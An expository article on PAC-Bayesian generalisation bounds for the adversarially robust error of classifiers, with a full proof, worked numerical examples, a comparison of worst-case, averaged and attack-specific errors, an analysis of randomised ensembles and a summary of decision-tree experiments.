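# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for adversarial robust error, and what they imply about unknown data distributions

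## Robust error and the PAC-Bayes inequality

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "lorry" to a photograph. Neural networks do this very well, but someone who knows the network can change the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small to notice and make the network mislabel it. Researchers call the altered photographs adversarial examples. A classifier is robust on a photograph if no alteration of a permitted size makes the classifier mislabel it.

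We can compute how robust a classifier is on pictures we already have, but predicting its robustness on new pictures is a statistical problem, and generalisation bounds are the standard tool for it. A generalisation bound limits the error on future data in terms of quantities that can be computed from the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds are generalisation bounds for randomised classifiers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that for most training sets, the error on the training set is close to the error on new data. David McAllester published the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, and Farnia, Zhang and Tse extended the approach to adversarial examples in 2018. The whole literature builds on one inequality, whose proof takes about a page.

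### Sample, source and robust error

Let $D$ be a fixed, unknown probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. The training sample $S$ consists of $m$ independent draws from $D$, and future examples will also be independent draws from $D$. The error of a classifier $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \neq y$ on a new pair drawn from $D$. Its empirical error is the fraction of the $m$ training pairs on which $h(x) \neq y$.

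Robustness needs one more ingredient, a set of permitted changes. Choose a norm and a radius $\varepsilon$, and let an adversary replace $x$ by any $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$. A common choice for small colour images is the maximum norm with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. The robust loss of $h$ on a pair is then

$$\ell_\varepsilon(h; x, y) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x') \neq y],$$

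which equals 1 if some permitted change makes $h$ err and 0 otherwise. The robust error $R(h)$ is the average of this loss over $D$, and the empirical robust error $\hat R(h)$ is its average over the sample.

Suppose a classifier divides the plane with a vertical line, answering "left" on one side and "right" on the other. A point whose true label is "left" sits 0.3 units to the left of the line, so the classifier gets it right. The adversary can move the point anywhere within a disc of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the whole disc lies to the left of the line and the classifier is robust there. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the adversary can move the point across the line, so the example counts as a robust error even though the classifier labels the original point correctly. The disc contains its centre, so robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, and increasing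 $\varepsilon$ can never lower it. Real images have thousands of dimensions, so the ball around an image has many more directions in which it might cross the boundary.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, define the robust generalisation gap as $R(h) - \hat R(h)$. A gap near zero means that robustness on the training set is a fair estimate of robustness in use.

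### Adversarial training and the gap it leaves

The usual way to obtain a robust network is adversarial training. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, write it as a minimum over a maximum: find the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}(\theta; x_i', y_i).$$

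CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It replaces the 0-1 loss because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. In practice, training alternates between altering each image in a batch to raise the loss and updating the weights on the altered images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds each alteration by taking a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and projecting back into the ball after each step. A typical recipe for small images uses ten steps of size 2/255 inside a ball of radius 8/255.

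This works well on the training set, but not necessarily on new images. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) trained VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same format with a hundred classes). They measured the ordinary gap after ordinary training and the robust gap after adversarial training, both in percentage points.

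| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard generalisation gap | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Robust generalisation gap | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |

Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap of 78.82 points on CIFAR-100 means that the network classified at most 21.18% of new images correctly under attack. The table's two rows describe different networks, since adversarial training produces different weights. The rise in the gap from 9 to 51 points on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects both a harsher test and a different network.

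Gaps of this size were normal in early work. Xiao, Fan and colleagues cite a residual network that reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 47% on the test set. Methods have improved a good deal since. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared eight training methods on one architecture, a wide residual network, using a ten-step PGD attack. The robust gap ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.1 to 15.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs, they halved the radius to 4/255, and the gap ranged from 8.7 to 19.7 points.

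A small gap can coexist with a large robust error, though. The method with the 2.9-point gap on CIFAR-10 reached 61.9% robust accuracy on test images, which puts its training accuracy at about 65%. The early result was nearly 100% in training and 47% on test images. The gap is therefore about 50 points smaller, but only 15 of those points came from higher test accuracy, and the other 35 came from lower training accuracy. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it is a reason to track the robust error as well as the gap. A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the robust error itself, and that limit includes the training error.

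Part of the trouble is robust overfitting, which develops late in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical learning curve for a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10, in which robust test accuracy jumps at epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops, and then falls as training continues. Some of the difficulty may also lie in the task itself. *Does Order Matter* (2026) collects results showing that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data, and that bounds on the robust gap must grow with the dimension of the input unless the problem has further structure.

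### Prior, posterior and the random classifier

If a classifier $h$ is fixed before the sample is drawn, its robust losses on the $m$ examples are independent, and each equals 1 with probability $R(h)$ and 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, with $m = 60{,}000$ the robust error exceeds the empirical robust error by more than 0.005 in at most 5% of samples.

Training invalidates this argument because it chooses $h$ based on the flips. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats all of learning as a selection problem of this kind. Among enough poor candidates, some will perform well on the sample by luck, and a procedure that searches for good sample performance will find them. For a finite list of $N$ candidates, adding $\ln N$ to the numerator of the Hoeffding term accounts for this search. A neural network's weights are chosen from a continuum,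 so $N$ is infinite and a different correction is needed.

In PAC-Bayes, the learner chooses a probability distribution over classifiers rather than a single classifier. The prior $P$ is fixed without the sample, while the posterior $Q$ may depend on the sample in any way. The randomised, or Gibbs, classifier draws a fresh $h$ from $Q$ for each input $x$ and outputs $h(x)$. Its robust error is the average $R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]$, and likewise $\hat R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]$. This definition assumes that the adversary acts after the draw and attacks the particular $h$ drawn. *S2O* (2026) distinguishes the Gibbs classifier from its deterministic counterpart, the majority vote weighted by $Q$. People usually deploy a single trained network, which is neither of these, and a guarantee for that network takes further work.

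The price of the search is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}\right],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the two densities. It is zero when $Q = P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on classifiers that $P$ considered unlikely. As *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) points out, it is infinite if $Q$ puts weight where $P$ puts none.

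Two cases give a feel for the scale. If $P$ is uniform over $N$ classifiers and $Q$ sits entirely on one of them, the KL term is $\ln N$, the same price as before. A KL term of 5,000 thus corresponds to picking one candidate out of $e^{5000}$, or to drawing about 7,200 bits of information from the data. For networks the usual choice is Gaussian. Let $P$ scatter the weights around a starting point $w_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and let $Q$ scatter them around the trained weights $w$ with the same $\sigma$. Then

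$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w - w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a KL term of 5,000 means that training moved the weights a distance of 10. More noise makes the term smaller but also makes the random networks perform worse. Without noise, the term is infinite, so the basic inequality gives no useful bound for a single network with real-valued weights.

The bound holds whether or not anyone believes in the prior $P$. Seldin stresses that the prior is an auxiliary device and the guarantee is frequentist, so a badly chosen $P$ makes the bound loose but not false. He compares older measures of complexity, which penalise the whole class of candidates in advance, to a buffet with a fixed entry price. The KL term is more like a bill at the exit for the dishes actually taken.

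### The inequality in two forms

Fix $P$, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a confidence parameter $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for every posterior $Q$ at once:

$$R(Q) \;\le\; \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

This is the square-root form. The tighter version, which Seldin credits to Matthias Seeger, measures the distance between the two errors differently. For two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, write

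$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} + a\ln\frac ab,$$

the KL divergence between a coin with bias $a$ and a coin with bias $b$. The kl form is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The kl form gives an upper bound on $R(Q)$, namely the largest $b$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|b)$ is at most the right-hand side. This $b$ can be found by numerical search. The square-root form follows from the kl form by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) \ge 2(a-b)^2$, so it is never tighter.

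Because the guarantee covers every posterior at once, a user can try a thousand training procedures, compare the results and keep the best without invalidating it, as long as $P$ stays fixed. The probability $1-\delta$ is over the draw of the training sample. The inequality fails for some $Q$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, and a user cannot tell from the data whether theirs is one of them.

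### The proof

It is enough to prove the kl form. The argument has three steps, and only the last two involve probability over samples.

The first is a change of measure. For any function $\varphi$ of a classifier and any $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

To see this, we move the KL term to the left, which gives the average over $Q$ of $\ln\big(e^{\varphi(h)}\,p(h)/q(h)\big)$. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this is at most the logarithm of the average over $Q$ of $e^{\varphi(h)}\,p(h)/q(h)$. Averaging over $Q$ multiplies by $q(h)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves an average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over $P$. Alquier, in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), traces the finite case to Kullback and the general one to Donsker and Varadhan. The lemma is useful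 here because it bounds an average over any $Q$, including one chosen using the data, in terms of an average over the fixed $P$. We apply it with $\varphi(h) = m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$, which is large when $\hat R(h)$ is far from $R(h)$.

The second step bounds the exponential average for one classifier fixed in advance. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, shows that for $m \ge 8$

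$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{\,m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\Big] \le 2\sqrt m.$$

His calculation is worth following, because it explains how the bound can do without any knowledge of $D$. Write $r$ for the unknown $R(h)$. The number $k$ of robust errors in the sample has a binomial distribution, so the value $k$ occurs with probability $\binom{m}{k} r^k (1-r)^{m-k}$. When the sample contains $k$ errors, the exponential equals

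$$\left(\frac{k/m}{r}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-k/m}{1-r}\right)^{m-k}.$$

Multiply the two expressions and every $r$ cancels. The expectation is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)^{m-k},$$

a number that depends on $m$ alone (if $r$ is exactly 0 or 1 the expectation is simply 1). The terms for $k=0$ and $k=m$ contribute 1 each. Stirling's formula puts each of the others close to $\sqrt{m/(2\pi k(m-k))}$, and their sum comes to roughly $\sqrt{\pi m/2}$, so the total stays under $2\sqrt m$. For losses that take values between 0 and 1 rather than only the two endpoints, Maurer uses convexity to show that the 0-1 case is the worst one.

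The third step is Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. The random quantity is

$$Z(S) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\Big[e^{\,m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\Big].$$

Its mean over samples is an average over $S$ of an average over $P$. Because $P$ does not depend on $S$, the two averages can trade places, and by the second step the mean is at most $2\sqrt m$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $Z(S) \le 2\sqrt m/\delta$. Put this into the change of measure:

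$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta} \quad\text{for all } Q.$$

Since kl is jointly convex, the kl of the averages is at most the average kl. We can therefore replace the left side with $m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|R(Q))$, and dividing by $m$ completes the proof.

Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. He also shows that for 0-1 losses the expectation in the second step is at least $\sqrt m$, so removing the $\sqrt m$ from the logarithm, if possible at all, would require a quite different proof.

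### Why robust error fits without any change

The proof above is written for robust error $R$, but it also holds for ordinary error. It requires only that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and depends on one classifier and one example. The robust loss meets both conditions. To evaluate it at $(x_i, y_i)$, the adversary searches a ball around $x_i$ for a point where $h$ errs, without using any other example, so with $h$ fixed, the $m$ robust losses are as independent as the examples. Xiao, Sun and Luo therefore call the robust version a direct corollary of the ordinary one.

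The argument also does not depend on the shape of the perturbation set. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same method for graph classifiers, replacing each graph with its worst admissible perturbation. If the adversary had a single budget to divide among all $m$ examples, the loss on one example would depend on the others, and the second step would fail.

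This ease is a little surprising, because the same extension was difficult for bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Xiao, Fan and colleagues describe the attempt to bound the robust gap this way. The standard proofs for deep networks work through the layers one at a time and treat the inputs as fixed, but adversarial examples depend on the whole network, so they shift whenever a layer changes. Two groups posed the question in 2018, and it stayed open for several years. The PAC-Bayes proof avoids this difficulty because it does not use the classifier's internal structure, but the difficulty returns when the bound is converted from the random classifier to a single network.

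This ease also limits what the inequality can explain. The radius $\varepsilon$ enters the right-hand side only through $\hat R(Q)$. For a given posterior, the penalty is the same at $\varepsilon = 0$ as at any other radius fixed in advance, so the inequality allows the same gap for robust error as for ordinary error. It cannot by itself explain why the robust gap is 51 points and the ordinary gap is 9. For the bound to reflect that difference, adversarial training must produce a posterior $Q$ further from the prior than ordinary training does.

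Rearranging the inequality quantifies "further". Outside the unlucky samples, a Gibbs classifier with gap $g$ must have a KL term of at least $2mg^2 - \ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$, whatever the prior. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Suppose that random networks scattered around the two VGG networks have the same gaps as the networks themselves, and take $\delta = 0.05$. Then the gap of 9.21 points requires a KL term of at least about 840, and the gap of 51.41 points requires at least 26,400.

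### A worked example

Take $m = 60{,}000$, the size of the MNIST training set, with an empirical robust error of 0.10, a KL term of 5,000 and $\delta = 0.05$. The confidence term is $\ln(2\sqrt{60{,}000}/0.05) = \ln 9{,}798 \approx 9.19$. In the square-root form the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000 + 9.19}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.204,$$

and the ceiling on the robust error is about 0.30. In the kl form the right-hand side is $5{,}009.19/60{,}000 \approx 0.0835$. Trying values of $b$ gives $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.260) \approx 0.0806$ and $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.265) \approx 0.0848$, so the ceiling lies between them, at about 0.26.

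The table repeats the calculation for a KL term ten times larger and for a KL term of zero. Its last column uses the constants from the version that Xiao, Sun and Luo quote, where the penalty is $2\sqrt{2(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2m/\delta))/(m-1)}$.

| KL term | kl form | Square-root form | Xiao, Sun and Luo's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 2.68 |

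At 50,000, both of the sharper forms still exclude some error rates, but a guarantee that the classifier will fail on at most 71% of new examples is of little use. The bound in the last column exceeds 1, so it is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. The older constants make the penalty about four times as large for the same data and classifier, which is harmless in a theorem about growth rates but matters a great deal when calculating a numerical bound.

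The confidence level has much less effect on the bound. With a KL term of 5,000, lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the square-root bound by about 0.0002. The bound depends mainly on the ratio of the KL term to $m$, which is one twelfth here.

The kl form improves most on the square-root form when the empirical error is small, because its penalty near zero shrinks like $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. With an empirical robust error of zero and a KL term of 5,000, the square-root form gives a bound of 0.20 and the kl form gives 0.08. The advantage is modest when the error is far from zero, as it often is for adversarially trained networks on hard data. The 2026 training accuracy of about 65% on CIFAR-10 is an example.

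### What the guarantee rests on

The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of $D$, the architecture or the training algorithm. It does have four premises.

- The examples are independent draws from $D$, and so are the future ones. A sample of 600 photographs, each copied a hundred times, has $m = 60{,}000$ on paper and the information of 600, and the moment bound fails for it. Versions for some dependent sequences exist, such as the one in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, but they need their own proofs.
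- The prior is fixed without the sample. Imagine ten classes with purely random labels and a lookup table that stores the training set. Setting $P = Q$ on that table after the fact makes the KL term zero and the ceiling less than 0.01, while the true error is 0.9. (Training the prior on separate data is allowed.)
- The loss is bounded. A loss of one million on one input in a million adds 1 to the average, and a sample of 60,000 will most likely miss that input altogether. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the inequality in this form covers the 0-1 robust error and leaves out the objective that adversarial training actually minimises.
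- Someone can compute the empirical robust error, or at least a number that is certainly no smaller. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, note that the maximum over the ball makes the exact robust loss intractable for deep networks. Running an attack yields only the failures that the attack happens to find, and an underestimate plus a penalty is no longer a ceiling.

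## Worst-case, averaged and attack-specific robust error

The exact robust error of a large network is infeasible to compute, so most papers measure an easier quantity and also call it robust or adversarial error. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to the particular error it is stated for, so to interpret a published bound we need to know which error that is and what the adversary is allowed to see.

### Four errors under one name

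Let $h$ be a classifier, $(x, y)$ an example, $u$ a perturbation of the input $x$, and $\omega$ a probability distribution over perturbations. $\omega$ may depend on the example. Four losses are in common use.

- The worst-case loss is $\ell_\varepsilon$ as defined above. It is 1 if any perturbation in the $\varepsilon$-ball makes $h$ err.
- The attack loss is 1 if the single perturbation returned by a named attack, such as PGD, makes $h$ err.
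- The averaged loss is the probability $p$ that a random perturbation from $\omega$ makes $h$ err.
- The averaged-max loss is the probability that at least one of $n$ independent draws from $\omega$ makes $h$ err, which is $1-(1-p)^n$.

Averaging each loss over $D$ gives an error rate, and the four rates can differ widely. For example, if 1% of the perturbations of an image fool the classifier, then on that image the averaged loss is 0.01, the averaged-max loss with $n = 100$ is about 0.63, and the worst-case loss is 1. The attack loss is 1 if the attack produces one of those perturbations and 0 otherwise.

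The averaged loss is by far the easiest to estimate. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains that testing $M$ noisy copies of an input gives the probability of a correct answer with an error of order $1/\sqrt M$, whatever the dimension. The worst-case loss depends only on whether that probability is below one, and no number of correct answers on random copies can prove that it equals one.

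In high dimensions, the loss on randomly perturbed copies of an input is a poor guide to its worst-case loss. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied why classifiers that fail under worst-case perturbations are fairly robust to random noise, and derived bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves. The effect appears even with a flat boundary. If the boundary is 0.5 away from an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, an adversary who can move a distance of 1 can cross it by moving straight towards it. A random step of length 1 spreads over 784 directions, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{784} = 1/28$. Crossing would take 14 standard deviations, which has a probability below $10^{-40}$. The worst-case loss is therefore 1, while the averaged loss is practically zero, and so is the averaged-max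 loss for any $n$ that a computer could handle.

Some researchers choose an averaged error on purpose. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider worst-case training overly conservative and ask for robustness to most perturbations rather than all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, built a benchmark for this kind of robustness. It is a sensible target if the perturbations come from a noisy camera, but it doesn't cover an opponent who searches for the rare perturbations that cause errors.

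### What an attack can certify

An attack tests one point in the ball, and a classifier that is correct there may still err at another. The error rate under an attack is therefore a lower bound on the robust error.

The attack loss meets the conditions of the PAC-Bayes inequality, so the inequality gives a valid upper bound on the error that the same attack will cause on new data, but not on the robust error. In the earlier worked example, a KL term of 5,000 and an empirical error of 0.10 gave a bound of 0.26. If the 0.10 came from PGD, and PGD had missed half of the vulnerable images, the empirical robust error would be 0.20 and the correct bound 0.39. The robust error could then be 0.30, which is above the 0.26 bound computed from PGD. Farnia, Zhang and Tse's 2018 bounds are attack-specific in this sense.

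We usually can't tell how much attacks miss. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that many papers use as their standard test, provides no way to check how close it gets to the worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that a high robust accuracy may therefore reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and the result alone doesn't show which. *AttackBench* (2024) found implementation faults that keep many attacks from reaching better solutions, or from running at all. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) list several published defences that stronger attacks later broke, including one they had broken themselves.

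Even the exact robust error, which uses the worst perturbation of each example, is an average over examples. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy may misclassify a particular group of inputs under almost any attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes audits that look for such inputs, on the grounds that the overall accuracy does not reveal them.

### Attacking each network or the whole vote

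When the classifier is random, we also have to specify when the adversary acts. Let $Q$ put weight 1/3 on each of three classifiers $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and take one example that all three label correctly before any perturbation. There are three natural adversaries. The first sees which classifier is drawn from $Q$ and then attacks it. The second knows $Q$ but must choose a perturbation before the draw. The third attacks the majority vote of the three classifiers, which is deterministic. Their success depends on where in the ball each classifier errs.

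| Where the classifiers err inside the ball | Adversary sees the draw | Adversary commits before the draw | Adversary attacks the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate regions, one per classifier | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ share a region, $h_3$ never errs | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Every pair shares a region, but no point fools all three | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three share a region | 1 | 1 | 1 |

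If the three classifiers err in separate regions, an adversary who sees which one is drawn can always choose a point where it errs, so the robust loss is 1. An adversary who must choose the point before the draw succeeds a third of the time, because at most one classifier errs at any point, and the loss is 1/3. The majority vote has a robust loss of 0, because the other two classifiers always outvote the one that errs.

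Seeing the draw never hurts the adversary, because the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the average. The vote can do better or worse than the random classifier. It does worse if $h_1$ and $h_2$ fail together, because they outvote $h_3$. Wherever the vote errs, at least half of the weight of $Q$ errs at the same point, so the vote's robust loss is at most twice the random classifier's against either kind of adversary.

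Papers differ on which definition they use. The Gibbs error $R(Q)$ in the PAC-Bayes inequality assumes an adversary who sees the draw, as does the risk defined by Mustafa and colleagues. Dbouk and Shanbhag, like *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), assume an adversary who chooses the attack before the draw, to maximise the expected error over it. An upper bound on $R(Q)$ also bounds this second error, but a low second error does not imply a low $R(Q)$.

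For that adversary, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member, and that its robust error is at least the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$, where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th lowest robust error among the members. The three separate regions attain this lower bound. A fixed ensemble that averages its members' scores can be less robust than every one of them, and so can a majority vote. For instance, suppose there are three classifiers and three examples, and on each example a single perturbation fools a different pair of classifiers. Each classifier then fails on two examples, while the majority vote fails on all three.

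Real networks rarely have separate weak spots, because a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool others. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Dbouk and Shanbhag's random mixture of four residual networks had a robust error of 47.9%, against 51.3% for a single network. A mixture of four equally robust networks with entirely separate weak spots would have had an error of about 13%.

### Averaged risks for a majority vote

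Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, built their theory on averaged errors of a vote. Labels are $-1$ or $+1$, and each voter $h$ returns a score between $-1$ and $+1$. The vote is

$$H_Q(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[h(x)]\big).$$

Finding the perturbation that fools this vote is intractable, so they draw perturbations from a distribution $\omega$ instead. Their averaged-max adversarial risk is

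$$A_n(H_Q) = \Pr\big[H_Q(x+u_j) \neq y \text{ for some } j \le n\big],$$

where $(x,y)$ comes from $D$ and $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are independent draws from $\omega$. The averaged adversarial risk is the case $n = 1$. Their Proposition 3 puts these risks in order: for $n' \le n$,

$$A_1(H_Q) \le A_{n'}(H_Q) \le A_n(H_Q) \le R(H_Q).$$

This is because $1-(1-p)^n$ grows with $n$ but never exceeds 1, while the worst-case loss is 1 whenever $p$ is positive. As $n$ grows, $A_n$ approaches the fraction of examples on which $\omega$ has any chance of finding an error. That fraction equals the robust error only if $\omega$ can find an error on every example that has one. The flat boundary in 784 dimensions shows that $A_n$ can approach this limit slowly when $\omega$ draws uniformly, so the choice of $\omega$ matters more than the choice of $n$.

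The PAC-Bayes inequality concerns averages over voters, so the vote needs one more step. Define the loss of a single voter at a perturbed input as $\frac12(1 - y\,h(x+u))$. For a voter that only ever answers $-1$ or $+1$, this is the 0-1 loss. Let $V(Q)$ be its average over voters, examples and perturbations. When the vote errs, the average of $y\,h(x+u)$ over the voters is at most zero, so their average loss is at least one half. Hence

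$$A_1(H_Q) \le 2V(Q),$$

and the same argument gives a factor of 2 for $A_n$. The doubling can be very wasteful. If every voter errs 30% of the time, independently of the others, a large vote is almost always right, and the bound on its error is still 0.6.

Theorem 6 of Viallard and colleagues bounds $V(Q)$. Draw $n$ perturbations for each of the $m$ training examples, and let $\hat V(Q)$ be the average loss over all $mn$ perturbed inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

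$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat V(Q)\,\big\|\,V(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The denominator is $m$, although the average runs over $mn$ inputs. Viallard and colleagues call this surprising and derive it from a theorem for dependent data. The theorem uses a graph with one node per perturbed input, where two nodes are joined if they come from the same original. Joined nodes must have different colours. The $n$ copies of one original are all joined to each other, so they need $n$ colours, and the same $n$ colours can be reused for every other original. Inputs of the same colour are independent because they come from different originals. The theorem divides the number of inputs by the number of colours, which gives $mn/n = m$.

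A shorter derivation is to average a voter's losses over the $n$ copies of each original. This leaves $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes inequality applies directly, with $2\sqrt m$ in place of $m+1$. At $m = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this change lowers the right-hand side by 0.0007. Extra copies make each of the $m$ numbers less noisy but add no new draws from $D$.

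### The averaged-max bound and the cost of disagreement

The averaged-max risk is harder to bound, because the perturbation that most hurts the vote depends on all the voters together. Theorem 7 gets around this by letting the adversary attack each voter separately. Let $U_i$ be the set of $n$ perturbations drawn for example $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, half the averaged-max risk is at most

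$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\Big[\max_{u\in U_i}\tfrac12\big(1-y_i h(x_i+u)\big)\Big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

This adversary sees the draw but has only $n$ perturbations to choose from. Computing the bound requires the loss of every voter on every perturbation, which can be slow. Viallard and colleagues therefore offer a looser version that attacks the voters jointly and adds a penalty for their disagreement. For each example, $\pi_i$ can be any distribution over the $n$ perturbations, as long as it is the same for all voters. The penalty is the average total-variation distance between $\pi_i$ and the point mass on a voter's own worst perturbation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here the distance is $1-\pi_i(u^h_i)$, where $u^h_i$ is the worst of the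 $n$ perturbations for voter $h$. The penalty is smallest when $\pi_i$ puts all its probability on the most common worst perturbation, so if 70% of the voters by weight share one, the penalty for that example is 0.3.

Voters with real-valued scores rarely agree on which perturbation is worst. Even among a hundred nearly identical perturbations, each voter's scores differ slightly, so the worst one varies from voter to voter and the penalty approaches 1. The bound includes twice the average penalty, so it is vacuous once that average exceeds one half. Replacing each score with its sign removes most of the problem. A voter that gives the same answer on all hundred perturbations has no single worst one, so we can break the tie by choosing the worst perturbation that the other voters share.

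### Experiments with decision trees

Viallard and colleagues tested the theory on six binary tasks. Three use MNIST digits (1 versus 7, 4 versus 9, 5 versus 6), and three use Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The voters are differentiable decision trees. At each node, a tree uses a random half of the pixels to compute a probability of going left. Each leaf holds a score between $-1$ and $+1$, and the tree outputs its expected score.

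Training first used about 7,000 examples to learn the trees and a prior $P$ over them, then another 5,000 to learn the posterior $Q$ by minimising the bound with $\delta = 0.05$. The second step only reweighted trees that were already good, which kept the KL term small. About 2,000 test images remained for measuring the errors.

For each image, Viallard and colleagues ran an attack for twenty steps, then added each of a hundred samples of uniform noise, at most 0.01 per pixel, to the result. They did this with PGD and with IFGSM, which repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient. So $\omega$ is concentrated around the output of one attack rather than spread over the ball, and the averaged risk is closer to an attack-specific error than its name suggests. This avoids the problem with random directions, but it also makes the guarantee specific to that attack.

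The attack has to target the vote under the prior $P$. An attack on the learned vote would depend on $Q$, and therefore on the whole sample, so the losses of a fixed voter would no longer be independent. Attacking each voter separately avoids this problem. Viallard and colleagues also used the 5,000 examples to pick the best of twenty candidate priors. Although $P$ must not normally depend on the sample, the bound still holds because they allow each candidate a failure probability of only $\delta/20$, which adds $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to the numerator.

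The table gives results for sign voters and a Euclidean perturbation radius of 1, with the noisy PGD attack used both in training and for the averaged risk. The last column shows the error of the learned vote under ordinary PGD aimed at that vote.

| Task | Averaged risk on test images | Theorem 6 bound | Test error under ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 versus 7 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| 5 versus 6 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.057 |
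| Top versus pullover | 0.077 | 0.203 | 0.108 |
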